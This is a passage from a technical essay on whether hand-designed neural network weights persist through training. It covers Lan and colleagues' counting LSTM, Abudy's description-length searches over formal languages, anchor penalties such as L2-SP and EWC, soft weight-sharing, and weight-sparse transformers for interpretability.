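Lan and colleagues used a more common type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory). It has a separate memory and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep, change and reveal. At each step,

new memory = keep gate × old memory + input gate × change

The task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. The golden network sets the change to +1 for an a and −1 for a b, and holds both gates at 1, so one memory value equals the number of a's minus the number of b's read so far. While the network reads b's, a third gate reveals this value, and the network predicts the end of the string when the value reaches 0.

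The gates have to stay extremely close to 1, so Lan and colleagues gave them biases of 127. With a bias of 5, the keep gate would be 0.993, and the memory would lose half its count in about 100 steps. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports that the gates of normally trained LSTMs rarely reach these extremes.

The golden network handled every string from n = 1 to n = 1,500 correctly, and Lan and colleagues say it can be shown to be correct for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest validation loss. This network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. One of its memory values rose and fell like a counter, but never reached 73 and ended slightly below 0. Across all the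 test strings, the trained network correctly predicted 77.3% of the symbols that were fully determined by earlier ones.

Both networks had a cross-entropy loss of 0.358. A third network, trained without stopping early, reached 0.357 but predicted only 65.0% of the test symbols correctly. It did better than the golden network on the training strings by fitting accidents of the sample, such as which string lengths happened to be common.

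With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 on large weights, the lowest loss Lan and colleagues found was about 37,000 near the golden network and 42 near the trained one. Most of the difference comes from the value 127, which is partly arbitrary, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the sigmoid to 1 at an input of about 18. Using 18 instead would make the penalty on the gates about 50 times smaller, but the golden network would still score much worse.

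To see where training might go from the golden network, Lan and colleagues plotted the loss around it. The network has 108 weights and biases, so they chose two random directions and calculated the loss on a 51 by 51 grid along them. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the lowest point on the grid was away from the golden network. The network at the lowest point still predicted 99.87% of symbols correctly with all three strengths of L2 penalty, but it predicted none correctly with the strongest L1 penalty. The trained network was in a smooth, bowl-shaped region for every objective they tried.

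These plots show that the golden network isn't at a minimum of the penalised losses, since one lower point nearby is enough to rule that out. A flat slice covers very little of a 108-dimensional space, though, so the plots don't show where training would end up.

A rival explanation for failures on long strings is that training never exposes the network to the situations those strings create. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) calls this the unexplored states hypothesis and reports that recurrent language models performed better on long texts when they had trained on longer ones. That suggests changing the training data rather than the objective. El-Naggar also found that longer training strings often helped, though rarely enough to make the counting exact.

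The two explanations are compatible. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) studied linear recurrent networks in a case where all the weight settings with the lowest possible loss behave identically up to the training length but differ beyond it. Longer training strings would eliminate some of the bad settings, but for any finite length there may be a counter that is accurate enough up to that length and fails later.

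Transformers show some evidence of the same problem. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that transformers trained with weight decay handled long texts best after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on a test of recall from long texts, but further training cut the score almost in half. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem. These transformers had no designed structure for training to abandon, so the result supports only the broader claim that lowering the training loss can make a network worse at what its users want.

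### Charging for information instead of size

Lan and colleagues proposed replacing L1 and L2 with description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data with its help. The aim is to minimise

|H| + |D : H|

where H is the network (the hypothesis) and D is the data. The second term is cross-entropy measured in bits. If the network gives the next symbol a probability p, that symbol costs −log₂ p bits, so a certain prediction costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. In the a-b language, the only uncertainty is the length of the string. After each a, another a follows with probability 0.7, and a perfect network needs 2.94 bits per string on average.

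For the first term, the researchers write each weight as a fraction. The code has one bit for the sign, followed by codes for the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number is a row of ones, one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its code is 11010, and the code for 5 is 1110101. A weight of 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

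By the same rule, 0.1 is 1/10 and also takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000 and takes 57. L1 and L2 instead penalise 0.02234 less, because it is smaller. Abudy (2025) gives an extreme example in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*. A network could in principle store the whole of *War and Peace* in the decimal digits of a single weight. L1 and L2 would hardly penalise that weight, because it would be less than 1, but its code would be at least as long as the book's.

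With this objective, the comparison between the two LSTMs reversed, with the golden network scoring about 3,920 bits and the trained one about 5,880. The golden network was also the lowest point in the plotted slice, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any random step turns neat weights into fractions with long codes, while the possible savings on the data are tiny. A well-fitting network with tidy weights is therefore almost bound to be the lowest point in such a plot, whether or not it is the best network overall. A stronger test would start a search from the golden network and check whether it finds a better one.

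### Six languages and a search that can leave the design

Abudy ran that test on six formal languages. Two were the a-b language and its extension to equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Two more were Dyck-1, which consists of correctly matched brackets, and Dyck-2, which has two types of bracket, so a network must remember the order in which they opened. The others were nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

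Each search started with a golden network for the language. In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm made random changes to networks, including their weights, neurons and connections, and kept the networks that scored better on the objective. It doesn't need gradients, so it can minimise description length, which gradient descent cannot do because code lengths change in jumps.

The table shows how much worse than optimal the selected network was on test strings, in per cent. When there was no penalty, Abudy capped the networks' code length at three times that of the golden network. Scores can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite.

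| Language | Code length before and after search with description length (bits) | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 → 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 → 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 → 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 → 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 → 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
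| English fragment | 870 → 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Description length gave the best test result for every language. On Dyck-2, the network selected with L2 encoded the training strings in 1,997 bits, compared with 2,122 for the golden network, but its test score was 21.3% worse than optimal. It fit the sample more closely by departing from part of the grammar.

Some of these gaps depend on how Abudy handled zero probabilities. If a network gives zero probability to a symbol that then appears, its cross-entropy is infinite, so Abudy replaced zeros with 10^−10. This replacement affected the L2 network for Dyck-2 and the description-length network for the English fragment. The latter network therefore treats some possible sentences as impossible, which the 2.0% in the last row does not show.

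The second column matters for the question of survival. Minimising description length left the code length unchanged for three languages, but the golden networks for those languages had come from earlier searches that minimised description length, so it isn't surprising that the same objective kept them. One source was *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper in which Lan and others evolved small networks and proved some of them correct for any input.

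Abudy wrote the networks for the nested sums and the English fragment by hand, and the search cut both to less than half their code length. Their performance stayed close to optimal, but the search removed much of what Abudy had written. Minimizing description length favors short solutions that fit the data, so the search will replace a person's design if it finds a shorter one, though the replacement may be easier to read.

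When Abudy let the search change only the weights and biases, the differences were smaller. On Dyck-2, the test gap was 0.0% with description length, 2.8% with L1 and 11.2% with L2. On the a-b language, every method stayed within 0.2% of the optimum. Much of the damage in the simpler languages therefore came from letting the search add and rewire neurons, which ordinary training can't do.

### Lost tidiness or a lost mechanism

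In the last experiment, Abudy used ordinary gradient descent to train golden networks for the three languages that could be solved with smooth enough activation functions. Training without a penalty increased the code length of the a-b network's weights from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the test gap rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. With L1, the code grew to 5,854 bits and the gap to 0.5%, and with L2, to 5,610 bits and 0.3%. Abudy concludes that training with these objectives consistently moves networks away from the golden solution and degrades their performance.

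Tiny changes to the weights are enough to cause the twentyfold increase in code length, so the increase does not by itself show that training destroyed the design. A weight of 2 takes 9 bits to encode. If it moves to 2.001, the fraction becomes 2,001/1,000 and takes 45 bits. If it moves only a hundredth as far, to 2.00001, it takes 73 bits, so a smaller change can produce a longer code.

Other figures suggest that the weights moved very little. Without a penalty, the sum of their absolute values went from 56.86 to 57.87, and the sum of their squares from 718.73 to 728.90. Larger changes could have cancelled out in these totals, but the totals are consistent with weights that stayed close to their starting values. Numerical persistence was therefore probably high, even though strict pattern persistence was lost. Some of the movement may have been between settings that fit the data equally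 well.

The tiny test gap is a poor measure of whether the counting mechanism was intact. Abudy's test includes very long strings but weights each one by its probability, and strings with 73 or more a's have a combined probability of about 7 in a trillion. A network that failed on all of them, as Lan and colleagues' trained LSTM may have done, could still have a test gap close to zero. Abudy reports no ablations or other interventions on the trained networks, so the experiment does not establish whether the mechanism persisted.

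Training without a penalty had a similar effect on the other two languages, raising their test gaps by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. The penalties did more harm. For Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and to 4.4% with L2. However, Abudy used a penalty strength of 1, which is much higher than usual. The L2 run also stopped long before it reached the minimum of its loss. It reduced the a-b network's sum of squares only from 719 to 708, so the result shows the direction of the drift but not where it would end.

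Abudy anticipates the objection that gradient descent often finds good networks in practice, and replies that it may succeed because it minimises the loss incompletely, which wouldn't make the objective right. Lan and colleagues' best trained LSTM used early stopping, which fits this argument. But someone who wants to keep a design cares where the weights are when training stops, and incomplete training may keep them close to that design.

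The gradient-descent experiment also did not include a run with a description-length penalty, although smooth approximations to description length exist, so it does not show whether such a penalty would have kept these designs in place. The networks were tiny, and Abudy lists a single random seed for the experiments.

Rounding the trained weights would help show whether training had damaged the design or only blurred it, since rounding should restore a blurred design. Abudy reports no such test, but El-Naggar had tried it on the four-layer bracket network. After training from the correct weights with cross-entropy, the network scored 100% on short test strings and 52.3% on long ones. In runs where El-Naggar rounded the weights to the nearest whole number after training, the network scored 92.8% on long strings.

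Rounding therefore recovered most of the ability to handle long strings without further training, which suggests that much of the design was still there. But the original design scored 100%, so rounding didn't restore it completely. Accuracy on the short strings also fell to 87.9%, although the scores imply that this test had only about 11 strings. El-Naggar's simpler bracket counter did better. It started with noise of up to 0.1 in its weights and was trained with the clipped output. It then scored 54.4% on long strings, and 100% once El-Naggar rounded the weights.

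Rounding can also expose exact structure in networks that nobody designed. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) describes a method for turning trained recurrent networks into Python programs. One step converts noisy activations into bits and whole numbers. In one network, the activations lay on a grid that the researchers read as pairs of whole numbers.

Rounding at the end is risky because some weights may have drifted closer to the wrong whole number. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) tries to avoid this by pulling the weights gradually towards −1, 0 and 1 during training, so that the final rounding changes little.

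## The view that weights can be held to a design by penalties and constraints

If training moves weights away from a design because the loss is lower elsewhere, the trainer can change the loss or restrict how the weights move. Researchers developed most of the tools for this for other purposes, such as reducing a trained network's memory use or keeping it from forgetting an old task. The main experiments with these tools start from trained networks, so they provide only indirect evidence about hand-designed weights.

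### Freezing and small steps

The strictest method is freezing, which excludes chosen weights from training. Zhang and colleagues froze their transplanted subnetworks, so every weight in them kept its exact value. But frozen weights can't adapt to a new task, so the trainer has to know in advance which parts of the design won't need to change.

Freezing can also protect less than it seems to. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The network then uses

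W = W₀ + AB

If a frozen weight is 1 and the matching entry of AB reaches −1, the network behaves as if the weight were 0. The stored weights still match the design, but the design no longer determines what the network does.

A small learning rate is a looser restriction. Take a single weight with the design value w₀ = 1, and suppose the loss on a new task is lowest at w* = 2. Near its lowest point, a smooth loss is roughly ½h(w − w*)² plus a constant. The number h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from w*. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the weight is at

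w* + (1 − ηh)^t (w₀ − w*)

With h = 10 and η = 0.01, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the weight reaches 1.65 after 10 steps and 1.995 after 50. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it gets there in about ten times as many steps. With h = 0.1 and the original learning rate, the weight has only reached 1.05 after 50 steps. Short training with small steps therefore keeps the design only where the loss is nearly flat. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning tends to end near its starting point for this kind of reason, and adds a penalty to make the tendency explicit.

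### An anchor on one weight

That penalty is an anchor, which charges every weight for moving away from its starting value. The trainer minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ)²

where L is the loss on the new task and λ is the strength of the anchor. For the single weight, the total is ½h(w − w*)² + ½λ(w − w₀)². Its slope is zero when h(w − w*) + λ(w − w₀) = 0, so training settles at

w = (hw* + λw₀) / (h + λ)

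This is an average of the value that suits the new task, weighted by the curvature, and the design value, weighted by the anchor strength. Ordinary weight decay is the same penalty with w₀ = 0. The table shows the final weight when λ = 1.

| Curvature h | With an anchor at 1 | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the loss is steep, the weight moves most of the way to 2 under either penalty. When the loss is flat, the anchor keeps the weight at its design value, while weight decay pulls it to zero. The anchor's protection doesn't wear off as training continues, unlike that of a small learning rate.

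In a network with many weights, the loss can be flat along a combination of weights even though it is steep along each one separately. Rescaling a neuron in the |x| network is an example. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) shows that if the loss is close to a quadratic bowl, the same average applies along each of a set of independent directions, with the curvature in that direction replacing h.

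An anchor can therefore distinguish between equally good networks. An anchor at the original |x| network penalises both the swapped and rescaled versions more than the original, whereas weight decay does this only for the rescaled one. The earlier repair left the damaged neuron's weights at about −1.20 and 0.83, but even a weak anchor would go on to move them back to −1 and 1.

But when the new task conflicts with the design, keeping the design means giving up most of the learning. With h = 10, holding the weight within 0.1 of its design value requires an anchor strength of 90, and the new task's avoidable loss then falls only from 5 to 4.05.

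A squared penalty is also poor at keeping exact patterns. Its slope is zero at the design value, so any pull from the new task moves the weight at least slightly, and a compiled network's zeros become small non-zero numbers. An absolute-value penalty, λ|w − w₀|, keeps the weight exactly at w₀ unless the pull there is stronger than λ. With λ = 1, the weight stays at exactly 1 if h = 0.5, but moves to 1.9 if h = 10.

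Another option is a hard limit. Franke, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2024) replaced weight decay with an upper bound on the size of each weight matrix in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization Through Constrained Parameter Regularization*. A bound on each weight's distance from its starting value would work similarly. With a limit of 0.1, the example weight could move to 1.1 but no further, however steep the loss.

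### Anchors on trained image networks

Li and colleagues called the squared anchor L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", and tested it on ResNet-101, an image classifier. They fine-tuned networks trained on one of two large photograph collections, ImageNet or Places 365, on smaller collections. Because the new tasks had different categories, each network needed a new final layer. That layer had no pretrained weights to return to, so they applied ordinary weight decay to it.

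The table compares fine-tuning under weight decay with fine-tuning under the anchor. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on its original task when the researchers put the old final layer back.

| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay (%) | New-task accuracy, anchor (%) | Old-task loss, weight decay | Old-task loss, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
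| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The anchor improved the results in both columns because the old features were useful and the new datasets were small. It also beat weight decay combined with freezing, no matter how many early layers the researchers froze. The absolute-value version, which is best suited to keeping exact values, did worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which has trouble with the jump in the penalty's slope at the point where training starts.

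The advantage depends on the old features being useful. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed the improvement on the object-recognition data, but found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on tasks unlike ImageNet. Mixing the two worked best for most of its datasets, with weight decay on the upper layers so that they could specialise. Someone with a partly useful design could likewise anchor only the parts that the new task needs.

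Li and colleagues also compared individual units before and after fine-tuning on the dog breeds, measuring how much of the variation in each unit's new activations its old activations could explain. With the anchor, the share was close to 100% in the first layers and still about 60% in the deepest, whereas with weight decay it fell much lower. This is evidence that the units kept roughly the same roles. It doesn't establish mechanism persistence, because the researchers compared activations without intervening on them, and a share of 60% means the deepest layers may still have changed substantially.

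### Stiffer anchors for the weights that matter

An equal anchor on every weight restricts unimportant weights as much as important ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives each weight its own anchor strength:

L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, and w_A is the network's weights after training on the old task. Fᵢ is an estimate of how much weight i matters to the old task. It comes from the Fisher information, which averages the squared slope of the log-probabilities the network gives to answers. In the one-weight example, λF replaces λ. With h = 10, a weight with λF = 100 ends at 1.09, and one with λF = 0.01 ends at 1.999.

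Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to work because large networks have many weight settings that solve the same task, so one of them probably lies close to the old weights. A compact hand-built network has fewer such settings. The |x| network, for example, has no spare neuron that could learn a second task.

They tested the method on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. An equal anchor reduced the forgetting, but the network couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned each new task and kept the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication that shares the original's title, also found much less forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

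In a harder test, one network was trained on ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play scored 1, the maximum for each game, so the highest possible total was 10. With plain training, the total never rose above 1, because the network forgot each game when it moved on to the next. EWC let it play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks.

A further experiment tested the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that played Breakout. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly across all the weights, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that were harmless according to the estimates also lowered the score, so the method would allow some changes that damage the old skill.

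Protection also accumulates, so a weight moves less with each new task. Suppose each old task adds a penalty of strength 1 for moving a weight, and the new task's loss has a curvature of 1. After one old task, the weight moves halfway to the value that is best for the new task, and after ten it moves one-eleventh of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for a simplified network of fixed size, where the share of new information the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

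EWC needs a lot of memory for large models, because it stores the old weights and an importance value for each of them. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined EWC with LoRA by penalising the product AB. On a sequence of tasks from the CIFAR-100 image collection, accuracy after the last task was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties on A and B, and 87.9% with a penalty on their product. Only the product affects the network, so many pairs of A and B give the same network, as with the two weights of a neuron in the |x| network.

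EWC can protect hand-designed networks especially poorly. Common implementations estimate each weight's importance from the slope of the loss on the correct answers, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, a correct answer given 99% probability adds 2,500 times less to the estimate than one given 50%, if the outputs are equally sensitive to the weights. The |x| network makes no errors, so the estimate is zero for all four weights and EWC would not protect them.

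Two papers from 2026 address this. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign of the network's output scores while estimating importance, which makes confident correct answers look wrong and produces large slopes. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead divides out the size of each example's slope at the output. This raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet categories. Wiest's correction would not protect the |x| design, though, because an example with a slope of exactly zero still contributes nothing. An equal anchor, or one based on how much the outputs change regardless of the loss, would be safer for that design.

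### Pulling weights towards shared values

Anchors require a starting value for every weight. Another kind of penalty uses only the fact that a tidy design repeats a few values. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, described the weights with a mixture of Gaussians, which is a sum of several bell curves. Weights near the centre of a narrow curve are cheap, and weights between the curves are expensive. The penalty is

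−Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ N(wᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

where N is the height of a bell curve at the weight's value, μⱼ and σⱼ are the centre and width of curve j, and πⱼ is the share of weights it is meant to cover. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights, so nobody has to choose the shared values in advance.

The penalty pulls each weight towards the centres of the curves, most strongly towards those that are narrow and likely to account for it. With equal curves of width 0.1 at 0 and 1, a weight of 0.9 moves towards 1, a weight of 0.5 is balanced between them, and a weight of 0.45 moves towards 0. So if the new task pushes a designed weight past the midpoint, the penalty will pull it towards the wrong value.

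This makes soft weight-sharing better at keeping a pattern than at keeping a particular design. If the centres are at 1 and −1 with equal shares, the penalty is the same for the |x| weights as for input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1), which compute 2·relu(x). Only the prediction error distinguishes them. The centres can also move with the weights. If every weight of 1 becomes 1.1, the centre at 1 can shift to 1.1, and the pattern survives without the original values.

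Nowlan and Hinton, in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, tested the penalty on a task where repeated weights should help. The network received ten random bits and a copy shifted one place left or right, and had to classify the direction of the shift. It had 101 weights and only 100 training examples. Without a penalty, it got 67.3% of the test cases right. With the penalty using ten Gaussians, it got 97.1%, and the final mixture typically had five distinct peaks, none of them at zero. Weight elimination, a penalty that mainly removes small weights, reached 89.8%.

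The penalty also made a second network easier to read. This network predicted the yearly number of sunspots from earlier years, and Hinton (2013), in *The Origin of Variational Bayes*, summarised the weights of its eight hidden neurons as four rules. One was "high if high last year", and another predicted a high number if there had been many sunspots 6, 9 or 11 years earlier. Hinton read these rules from the weights by eye and did not test them with ablations.

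*Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) later used the idea to compress networks. It retrained them with a mixture penalty, then replaced each weight with the centre of its most likely curve. According to *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020), 17 starting curves merged into 6 values on a digit classifier, with little loss of performance. So a network with few distinct weight values can still work well, although six values spread over thousands of connections need not be readable.

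### A description length for gradient descent

Hinton pointed out a weakness in soft weight-sharing. Some weights have to be exact, while others can vary a lot without affecting the output, but the penalty takes no account of the difference. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, used a later version that does. Each weight becomes a small distribution with a mean and a width, and training minimises

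KL(weight distributions ‖ mixture prior) + bits needed for the data

The KL divergence measures how much a weight's distribution differs from the mixture of Gaussians, and here it gives the number of bits needed to describe the weight. If the mixture has two narrow, equal peaks at −1 and 1, a weight fixed at 1 needs 1 bit, to pick out one of the two peaks. A weight that is free to vary can have the same distribution as the mixture, in which case it needs 0 bits. The total number of bits is a form of description length, and unlike Abudy's code for fractions it changes smoothly, so gradient descent can minimise it.

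Shaw and colleagues proved that for suitable transformers, the minimum of such an objective approaches the best compression any computable model could achieve, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that minimum.

They tested this on parity, which asks whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. The transformers trained on strings of up to 20 symbols and were tested on strings of 21 to 40. One model's weights were compiled with ALTA from a program that moves one position per layer and flips a running answer at each 1. The others started from random weights. All of them got every training example right.

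| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the design, whose weights take about 3,200 times fewer bits, but training from a random start did not get close to the design. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent did not help, with 49.6% on longer strings.

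A smaller test, in which a two-layer network had to copy four binary inputs to its outputs, suggests one reason. A hand-built solution required 99 bits in total, while the best result from a random start required 337. The mixture had several narrow peaks in the hand-built solution but had collapsed to a single peak in the trained one, so it no longer pushed the weights to form separate groups.

The 100% in the parity table is good evidence that the design scores well on this objective, but no evidence of numerical, pattern or mechanism persistence. Shaw and colleagues scaled up the compiled weights so that the activations sat on the flat parts of a squashing function, which made the network less sensitive to noise. They also gave each weight a narrow distribution centred on its compiled value and calculated the best mixture directly. The training settings for the parity experiments include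 50,000 steps, but the paper does not report whether the compiled model went through them or how far its weights moved. An optimiser that started from the design and only lowered the objective could not end at the 2.8-million-bit network, but it could still move to a shorter solution, as Abudy's searches did.

### Keeping the values but losing the meaning

Even if penalties held every weight at its designed value, a weight's function could still change, because it depends on what the rest of the network sends it. Suppose an earlier layer passes x to the |x| network, and training changes that layer so that it passes x² instead. All four designed weights can stay frozen at 1 and −1, so the design has complete numerical and pattern persistence. But the second neuron, which handled negative inputs, now never switches on, because x² is never negative.

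Anchoring every layer increases the penalty on such changes, but for some the penalty remains small. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) used L2-SP without anchoring all the weights, and found that this choice was crucial to its performance. A new neuron whose input weights start near zero can turn in almost any direction with little penalty, and training can then scale up its output weights. This helps the network learn, but it also means the network can acquire a new feature with a large effect while its anchored weights hardly move.

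Language models show a similar gap between weights and behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning that suppresses some of a model's behaviour. At every step, an anchor moved each weight a fixed fraction of the way back to its pretrained value. This stopped the weights from drifting ever further, and delayed or prevented the loss of the model's internal representations. It did not stop the suppression, which needed only a small change in the weights that the fine-tuning gradient could maintain against the anchor. This is partly good news for keeping a design's internal variables readable, since the representations lasted even though the model stopped acting on them.

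Distance between weights also seems to be a weak predictor of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared several measures after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The total absolute change in the weights scored 0.34 as a predictor, and the change weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC, scored 0.58. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task, which scored 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between output change and forgetting across its own models and datasets, so output change isn't always a reliable predictor either. These figures concern what models can do, and a model could keep its abilities while changing how it produces them.

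Anchoring weights can help preserve what neurons represent, although the objection is right that it doesn't guarantee this. Changing what a neuron represents usually requires some weights to move, and Li and colleagues' comparison of activations suggests that anchoring the weights keeps many units close to their old roles. The protection is strongest when the anchor covers everything that feeds into the designed part, and weakest when trainable layers come before that part.

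A trainer could also penalise changes in meaning more directly. Wiest chooses a quantity that new training should preserve and derives the matching penalty on the weights. The quantity can be any smooth function of the network, so it could be one of the design's own variables, such as the count in the a-b network's memory after each symbol. Wiest tested the method on losses and outputs, but not on designed variables. A penalty on changes to the count would protect it only on the strings used to calculate the penalty, and only while the weights stayed close enough to the design for the approximation to hold.

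## The view that readability should be trained in from the start

Anchors can only protect a design that someone has already written, and nobody knows how to write one for most of what a language model does. Even at recognizing handwritten digits, the networks Astra wrote were right only half the time.

The alternative is to let training find a solution but restrict its form so that a person can read the result. The restriction with the most evidence behind it is weight sparsity, which forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. Compiled networks also have this property, as does Astra's Breakout network, which uses 4% of its weights. In a weight-sparse network, however, training determines which weights are zero.

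### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Each training step begins with an ordinary update to all the weights. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7, the matrix becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The optimiser still calculates a gradient for the zeroed weights, so one of them can become nonzero again if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

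Training works better if the network starts out less sparse. Gao and colleagues began with every weight in use and gradually lowered the number allowed to be non-zero over the first half of training. They also kept at least four non-zero weights per neuron to reduce the risk of neurons no longer contributing to the network.

An L1 penalty grows with the size of the weights, so it pulled golden networks away from exact solutions. A limit on the number of non-zero weights doesn't penalize large ones, although Gao and colleagues also applied ordinary weight decay, which does. They tried replacing the limit with a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights, but the predictions were slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

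A network is easier to trace when each neuron has few connections, because the number of paths multiplies at each step. If a neuron takes input from 2,048 others, and each of those takes input from 2,048 more, about 4.2 million two-step paths lead into the first neuron. If each neuron has only four inputs, there are 16 such paths.

Sparsity should also make individual neurons easier to understand. Ordinary networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A neuron with only a few connections can't help store as many concepts.

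Requiring most weights to be zero also leaves fewer ways for equally good networks to look different. In an attention head, a change to one matrix can be offset by a change to another, but most such changes would fill in the zeros, so they are ruled out. Reordering the neurons remains possible because it only moves the zeros around. A sparse network therefore still has many equivalent versions, but they are all about equally easy to read.

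### Small circuits for simple tasks

To test whether the networks had become more readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that can do the task by itself.

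They found the circuits by pruning, a second round of training that switches off as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Switching a part off means fixing its output at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the network depended on it.

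The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and 9 edges, which are non-zero weights between them. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network predicts.

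Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and an attention head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the network should fail to recognise long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. It did fail on them, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list also made the sparse network close the list with two brackets.

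These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because they are about how the whole network behaves on inputs not used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues analyzed only three tasks this way. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

Knowing the task in advance also helped. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might find it by reading the weights alone. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

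### When a small circuit is misleading

A circuit can be small and easy to read without being what the network uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the advantage was smaller.

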